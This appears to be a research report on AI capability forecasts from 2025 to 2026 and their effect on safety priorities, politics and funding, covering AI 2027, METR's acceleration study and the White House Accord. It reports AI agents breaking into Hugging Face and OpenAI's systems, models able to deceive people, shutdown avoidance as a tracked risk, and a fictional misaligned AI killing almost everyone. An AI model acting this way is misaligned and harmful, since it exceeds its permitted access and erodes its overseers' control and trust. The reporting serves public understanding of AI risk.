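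In early December 2026, Anthropic's official deadline had not quite passed. AI had met parts of the definition, most clearly in mathematics. In June, however, Anthropic had acknowledged large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue, and a Nobel Prize winner needs that kind of judgement. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that the technology had developed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is a wide margin given that Anthropic had named a date less than two years ahead.

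Amodei's warning about jobs has the most time left to come true. He gave it to Axios in May 2025 with a range of one to five years, and an interviewer was still asking him about it in July, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). By October 2026 AI had not had a large effect on overall employment. This does not refute the forecast, which runs until 2030, and entry-level office jobs could shrink a lot before the national figures changed much.

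### A research intern by September 2026

OpenAI announced its two research targets during a livestream in October 2025. The Information attributed them to Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, and remarked on how specific they were.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as an AI system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

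OpenAI's main figure was 3.1 days of AI work for every day of work by its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work people give to AI agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

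The claim is reasonable, since real interns also need supervision. But OpenAI could decide what counted as an intern and direct its own staff and chips towards the target. The timetable was therefore partly a plan, as Moore's Law was for the chip industry, and meeting it took good engineering as well as foresight.

OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It hopes such a system could do safety research, which was also the central idea of Superalignment. On letting AI improve itself without limit, the company wrote, "We do not yet know how to safely get all the way".

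### Which dangers came first

The companies' safety frameworks prioritized biological weapons and hacking. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. Amodei said in March 2025 that the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, was for models that could guide an unskilled person through work on a biological, chemical or radiological weapon that would normally require something like a PhD in virology. He thought that without safeguards, the number of people able to cause destruction with such weapons could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He said Anthropic's models might need ASL-3 safeguards within the year.

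OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI's ability to persuade people, and its ability to act on its own, including by avoiding shutdown. According to Epoch AI, the company dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. When it announced Superalignment, OpenAI had also mentioned disinformation, bias, addiction and economic disruption, but as subjects for its other safety work. These problems affect people who use ordinary chatbots, so concern about them doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

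Anthropic's recommendations to the White House link a predicted date to priorities most directly. The company first explained when it expected powerful AI, then listed six things the government should do. The first three were to test AI models for threats to national security, tighten controls on chip exports and improve security at AI companies. The next two were to build 50 gigawatts of power supply for AI by 2027 and speed up the government's own use of AI. The last was to prepare for economic effects, partly by collecting better statistics. None concerned bias or disinformation. The recommendations on power and government use show that expecting powerful AI soon could be a reason to build faster as well as to take precautions, as it had been for I. J. Good in 1965.

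The dates probably affected how urgent these dangers seemed more than how the companies ranked them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether it appears in 2026 or 2046, and Anthropic's safeguards depend on what the model can do, not on the year. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 ranking of AI's dangers also had little to do with timing.

In 2026 automated AI research became a higher safety priority. In May Anthropic's research institute published an agenda that included AI that does AI research as well as biological, cyber and surveillance threats, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June Anthropic warned that AI systems capable of building their own successors might increase the risk of losing control. It pointed out that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. Days later,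 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress "within the next few years". They proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, according to The Decoder.

This was close to the danger the Superalignment team had been working on. By 2026 the companies could see their own models doing much of the research, which probably did more than any new forecast to raise the priority of this danger.

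### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September.

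Pachocki had already suggested using perplexity to measure the limits. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain their predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Under his proposal, a company would promise not to go below a certain score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

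Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three problems with using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. It is also easy to manipulate. And companies that could not lower their perplexity any further would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead.

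Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had far more training in programming and could work alone for days. That model would be much more useful for automating AI research, the danger Kaplan most wanted to avoid, but the limit would apply equally to both.

The proposal depends much less on forecasts than Superalignment did. That team had four years to finish before superintelligence might arrive, so its plan could fail if superintelligence came sooner than forecast. Under the new proposal, companies would wait for safeguards, however long they took. It would still depend on companies keeping their promises, and OpenAI did not keep its promise about computing power.

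### Most forecasters were too slow

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders had expected it to be slightly faster. Someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

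Epoch AI reported on a different group, 421 people who had forecast at the end of 2024 what AI would achieve in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are some of the results from both articles:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
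| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's group) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem in 2025 (Epoch AI's group) | 2% | About 0.6% |

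Epoch AI's group predicted a FrontierMath result of 40% for 2025, and the actual result was 40.7%. But the group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for weapons of mass destruction to "high" that year, and OpenAI did. Many of the forecasters had not expected AI to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, roughly 28 years earlier, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such advances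 in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics had accused him of falling for company hype. However, he also scored his own forecasts, judging about half of them too slow and admitting that one, about revenue, might be too high. He credited the many forecasters who had expected no large effect on economic growth or jobs by now. Companies work hard to raise their test scores, so forecasts of those scores may not be a good guide to how quickly AI changes ordinary work.

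Forecasts for broader milestones are still cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Their recent record suggests these dates may be too late. But the standard covers every such occupation, and survey respondents have long given much later dates for whole occupations than for tasks.

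Company leaders' dates also need correcting, but toward later ones. OpenAI set its March 2028 target for an automated researcher 29 months in advance. Todd did not test his rule on forecasts that long, but if it holds for them, the automated researcher could arrive at any time from March 2028 to early 2033.

### Are the forecasts marketing?

The leaders of AI companies profit when people believe their technology is improving quickly. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a self-improvement "hype train". Other sceptics told Scientific American that Anthropic's warnings looked like a strategy to attract regulators' attention while it kept racing ahead. Kahn (2025),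 in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that the company's reputation for caution was also helping it win business customers.

This is a good reason to check the forecasts, as Amodei's claim about his company's code shows. But a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Independent experts, who had no shares to sell, made less accurate forecasts than the company leaders. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who in 2015 had publicly criticised effective altruists for their interest in AI risk, concluded in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he should have taken them more seriously. He now has a stake too, because he works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.

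Spending is one sign that company leaders believe their own forecasts of capability, because their companies would lose much of the money if demand for AI grew slowly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. According to Matthews, it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. The spending does not show that the leaders believe the warnings of danger, because a leader who was only pretending to worry would spend just as much.

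The useful evidence for that is what lab leaders have given up. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had cost the company real business. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress.

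OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in July and August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI was responding to an incident and a test result, so these decisions are evidence that it took the danger seriously, but they are little evidence of whether its leaders believed their predicted dates.

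The restrictions on Astra were also less disruptive than they first appear. In the following week, OpenAI used 59.2% less computing for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class, but researchers offset about 85% of the reduction by moving computing to other models.

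## The AI 2027 scenario, the backlash of 2025 and the revisions of 2026

By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, but their forecasts gave little idea of how events might unfold. On 3 April five forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed guess at the course of events (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution within a decade.

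In the story, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025, and by the end of that year a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in history. AI takes over the company's programming around the start of 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence exists by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI is misaligned, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to build systems it can understand, and people survive.

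Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, led the team, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned its material into a story. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises in which people acted out the events, and comments from more than 100 readers. They finished the disastrous ending first, then added the hopeful one to show how things could go better.

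The team included many numbers so that people could later check who had been right. For instance, OpenBrain trains one model with 200 times as much computing power as GPT-4. Kokotajlo had also made specific predictions in August 2021. He correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports, but he also predicted many things that didn't happen.

A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true as a whole. If it contains ten independent developments, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The team acknowledged that it was describing one of many possible futures, and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go.

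### A date in the title

The scenario's title caused more trouble than any of its details. At publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but its median estimates were later. The team added a prominent note explaining this on 22 November 2025, more than seven months later. Around then, Kokotajlo wrote that the team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published" and had since lengthened slightly. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied, "bro what". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the exchange first.

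Roon's confusion is understandable. Toby Ord observed that people tend to treat a named year as a deadline, and this year was in the title. Some readers also took the scenario as a prophecy of doom. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, described it as a claim that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years, although one of the scenario's two endings is hopeful. A vaguer title would have been more accurate, but fewer people would probably have read the scenario.

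One of those readers was the American vice president, JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance worried that China would not pause too. The scenario had reached him within seven weeks of publication, but there is no sign that it changed his priorities.

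### GPT-5 and the backlash

Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, recalls that forecast timelines for transformative AI became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. In the second half of the year, they became longer than they had been before those models appeared.

The release of GPT-5 in August was one reason for the change of mood. Sam Altman had said the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. It set records on several tests, but users ran into bugs and were angry that OpenAI had suddenly withdrawn its older models, a decision the company soon reversed.

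President Donald Trump's advisers treated the disappointment as a refutation. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," wrote David Sacks, the White House AI czar. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

GPT-5 was poor evidence for this, because the scenario's most important year was still 16 months away and Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected the AI agents of mid-2025 to bungle tasks. Krishnan had a better argument in December, when he wrote that "timelines keep expanding". Many forecasters were pushing their dates back.

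That month *MIT Technology Review* covered the backlash, drawing on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, feared that the most aggressive forecasts were setting up a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She worried that if AGI did not arrive in 2027, the public would stop listening even to people who had never predicted that it would. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to critics that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest", according to the interviewer's newsletter, Obsolete.

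Most interviewees said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Toner was no less concerned. She said that if AGI were possible within even 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it.

Russell's reply is a better defense of the claim that advanced AI would be dangerous than of many campaigners' urgency, much of which did come from short timelines.

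Gary Marcus, an AI critic who also wants more work on safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the warnings made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, by encouraging people to believe promises the companies had not yet kept. Some officials may have believed the promises because of the warnings. But investors could also see that the companies' revenue was growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the companies' power came from the warnings.

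### The team grades its own predictions

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model with later dates than before. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the scenario, AI had reached this level around the start of 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast was now late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

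In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened so far. They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had described, although most of their predictions without numbers were on schedule. These were some of the results:

| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
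| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027 puts superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the date further, to mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

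This grade looks fair, although forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was better to group the predictions by type first, which gave a lower result than a simple average of all the individual predictions (75%) or their median (84%).

They also had to account for a mistake in one of their original graphs, which showed how long a programming task AI could complete with 80% reliability. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as their model had actually implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published by mistake. In July, with more data, they raised their overall estimate of progress to about 75% of the predicted pace, which would put the end of the scenario around December 2028.

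### Dates move earlier again

By then the group had already reversed part of its December revision. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought it forward again and estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their medians changed as follows:

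| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain part of the April change. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. He also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from one that would take a person three years to one that would take a year, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him so much. At a doubling every four months, that judgement alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier.

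The August update added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading companies were working twice as fast as they would without AI, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

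The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's employees had reported an average fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while an experiment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its own result was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. But if the true figure was 1.2, the same calculation gives a date about a year later. Staff surveys can also mislead. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way the company had framed its questions.

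Lifland remained very uncertain. In August he gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest revision came less than three months later, on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had previously given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

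Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

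Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI was, by itself, speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the scenario, although the group had recently judged that AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario on most measures.

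Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, set out the reasoning:

1. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
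2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour, the labour must speed up by the square of this number, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate was a speed-up of ten times.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up. Cotra considered the METR assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the assessment had persuaded many people to shorten their timelines.

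The evidence is thinner than these reactions suggest. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on that attribution, which is the point that matters most. Even Cotra, who worked at METR, had not seen the full version.

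The published measurement has its own problems, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The measurement covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models had come close to the maximum score on many of the tests. Different ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other companies, it got a speed-up of 1.4 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

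A lower speed-up would make a large difference. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, one way to calculate its effect is to raise the total speed-up to the power of 0.8. A total of 2 gives about 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues found. METR said it would not be surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3, which would give about 1.2 or 2.4. At the lower end, AI would be helping with research more or less as Kokotajlo's group had expected.

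The group checked its forecast with several other methods. A simple extrapolation of the recent pace gave July or September 2027, one based on how much faster employees said they worked gave mid-2028, and the full model gave February 2027 when adjusted to match METR's estimate. Most of these results depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. The group also warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

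Some outside evidence supports an acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that capabilities had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, not to AI doing research.

The new forecast justifies preparing for automated AI research in 2027, but not being sure of the year. The group's dates had moved in both directions within twelve months, and the last change relied heavily on one document that was missing most of its best evidence. The condition about a slowdown will also make the forecast harder to grade, because the group will not have been wrong if companies slow down and no such AI appears in 2027.

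### Amodei's call and Trump's "hoax"

The political argument resumed two months before this revision. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

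On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

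Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now learn about dangerous AI by studying them. He believed that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

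He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

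Trump rejected the idea the next day and attacked it in a series of posts on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (AP, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' blasts data center opposition*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

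Trump and his allies mainly attacked the motives of people who warned about AI. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had grouped AI fears with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Sacks, who had left the White House but still advised the president, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

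A year earlier, Sacks had argued that the warnings had turned out to be wrong. That argument was probably less useful to him by September 2026, when most of the recent forecasts had underestimated the speed of AI progress and AI agents had attacked a real company. He could accuse people of bad faith however fast AI was progressing.

The opponents did make some arguments about policy. Trump said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies, and that slowing down would help China. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that Sacks argued Altman and Amodei could control their own pace without regulation. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help.

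### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

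An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as a term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The name therefore does not mean that the White House had accepted a forecast of superintelligence. Using outside auditors is a modest version of Amodei's first step, but the companies did not agree to slow down.

Kokotajlo's group wanted much more than Amodei's new proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) responded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calling for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. The group's model predicted that Amodei's proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic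 had promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

### What the backlash cost

The policy most at risk in 2025 was state regulation of AI. Trump wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from his budget bill on 1 July, and a second attempt in Congress had failed by early December. He then tried to impose the ban by executive order, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. GPT-5 came out after the first vote, so disappointment with it cannot explain why he wanted the ban. That disappointment may have made the order easier to defend, since his advisers had spent the autumn saying the warnings had failed.

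Several people told *MIT Technology Review* they feared that politicians would overreact to short-term disappointments and weaken two other laws, the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian safety law.

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed White House officials in May 2026, and they considered reviewing the most advanced models for 90 days before release. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reported that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected. According to Lawfare, the order he signed in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

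Sacks and the companies had argued that three months was an eternity in AI development and that China would catch up. Their argument relied on a forecast of rapid progress, which contradicted what Sacks had said about imminent AGI the previous August. The 90-day review would also have done little about the danger that most worried Kokotajlo's group, because companies could have kept using unreleased models for their own research during it.

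## Did forecasts move attention and money, or follow them?

Forecasts have influenced AI safety priorities most clearly inside organisations whose leaders believed them. Their effect on governments is much harder to find. The table below compares the eight cases, and the last column rates how well the evidence connects each forecast to what followed.

| Forecast | Danger put first | Money or institution that followed | Strength of the link |
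|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957–60: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Mass unemployment | National commission on automation, 1964 | Weak: people were mostly worried about factories |
| I. J. Good and others, 1959–72: human-level or ultraintelligent machines by about 2000 | Machine takeover | No research programme on takeover; British funding cuts | None for takeover, moderate for the cuts |
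| Edward Feigenbaum and DARPA, 1981–83: intelligent computers within a decade | Unreliable military software | A $600 million plan for military computing | Strong for the computing money, weak for safety |
| Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, 1988–2005: machines that match or surpass people by about 2030 | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Singularity Institute, 2000; AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Moderate |
| Holden Karnofsky, 2016: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Misuse and catastrophic accidents | Higher priority at Open Philanthropy; $30 million for OpenAI | Strong: the funder gave the forecast as a reason |
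| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Loss of control | Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Weak: ChatGPT and other scientists explain it at least as well |
| OpenAI, 2023: superintelligence possible this decade | Loss of control | Superalignment team | Strong for the promise of computing power, which OpenAI did not keep |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Loss of control | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Weak: the accord followed a real attack by AI agents and warnings from company leaders |

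Karnofsky and OpenAI's leaders could act on their own forecasts because they controlled budgets. Forecasters who had to persuade outsiders of a danger achieved much less, and the officials who did act usually had other reasons. DARPA's director did persuade Congress with a forecast in 1983, but he was asking for money to make machines more capable.

### A thousandfold increase in spending

Nobody has published one count that covers AI safety spending from the early 2010s to 2026, so the best available series combines counts of different things. In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published an early estimate that included the budgets of organisations explicitly aiming to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, but left out near-term AI policy. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work. It rose to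 $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had programmes.

High salaries at AI companies inflate the later figures. CEA assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, so recorded spending on a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could rise about tenfold even if the work stayed the same.

The best figures for later years come from the largest funder. Open Philanthropy's public database lists about $46 million in AI safety grants for 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion for 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security, and efforts to bring new people into the field. They are commitments, which often pay for several years of work. A $68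 million grant to Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose rough figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. On these figures, yearly funding has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2014. Changes in how safety funding is defined could explain a severalfold increase, but not most of that growth.

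The number of people working on AI safety has grown much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. For each organisation, the author counted staff from websites, LinkedIn and published research, then made an intuitive guess.

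The estimates for earlier years are unreliable because the author assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in the data from 2010, when the company was founded. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI at the time, while the model has about 50.

The next table sets the money and staff beside forecasts and AI releases:

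| Period | Safety money and staff | Forecasts | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–16 | Spending rises from $1.75 million to $6.56 million | Researchers' median for machines better at every task: 2061 (2016 survey) | Rapid progress in recognising images and speech |
| 2020–22 | Technical staff start growing faster; about 400 workers in all by 2022 | Median hardly moves, to 2059 (2022 survey) | GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 |
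| 2023–24 | Policy and advocacy staff start growing faster; Coefficient Giving commits $168 million in 2024 | Median moves to 2047 (2023 survey) | GPT-4 in 2023 |
| 2025 | About 1,100 workers; Coefficient Giving commits $351 million | Many timelines shorten, then lengthen | Reasoning models, GPT-5 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion | AI Futures Project moves its dates earlier | AI agents that do research and break into real companies |

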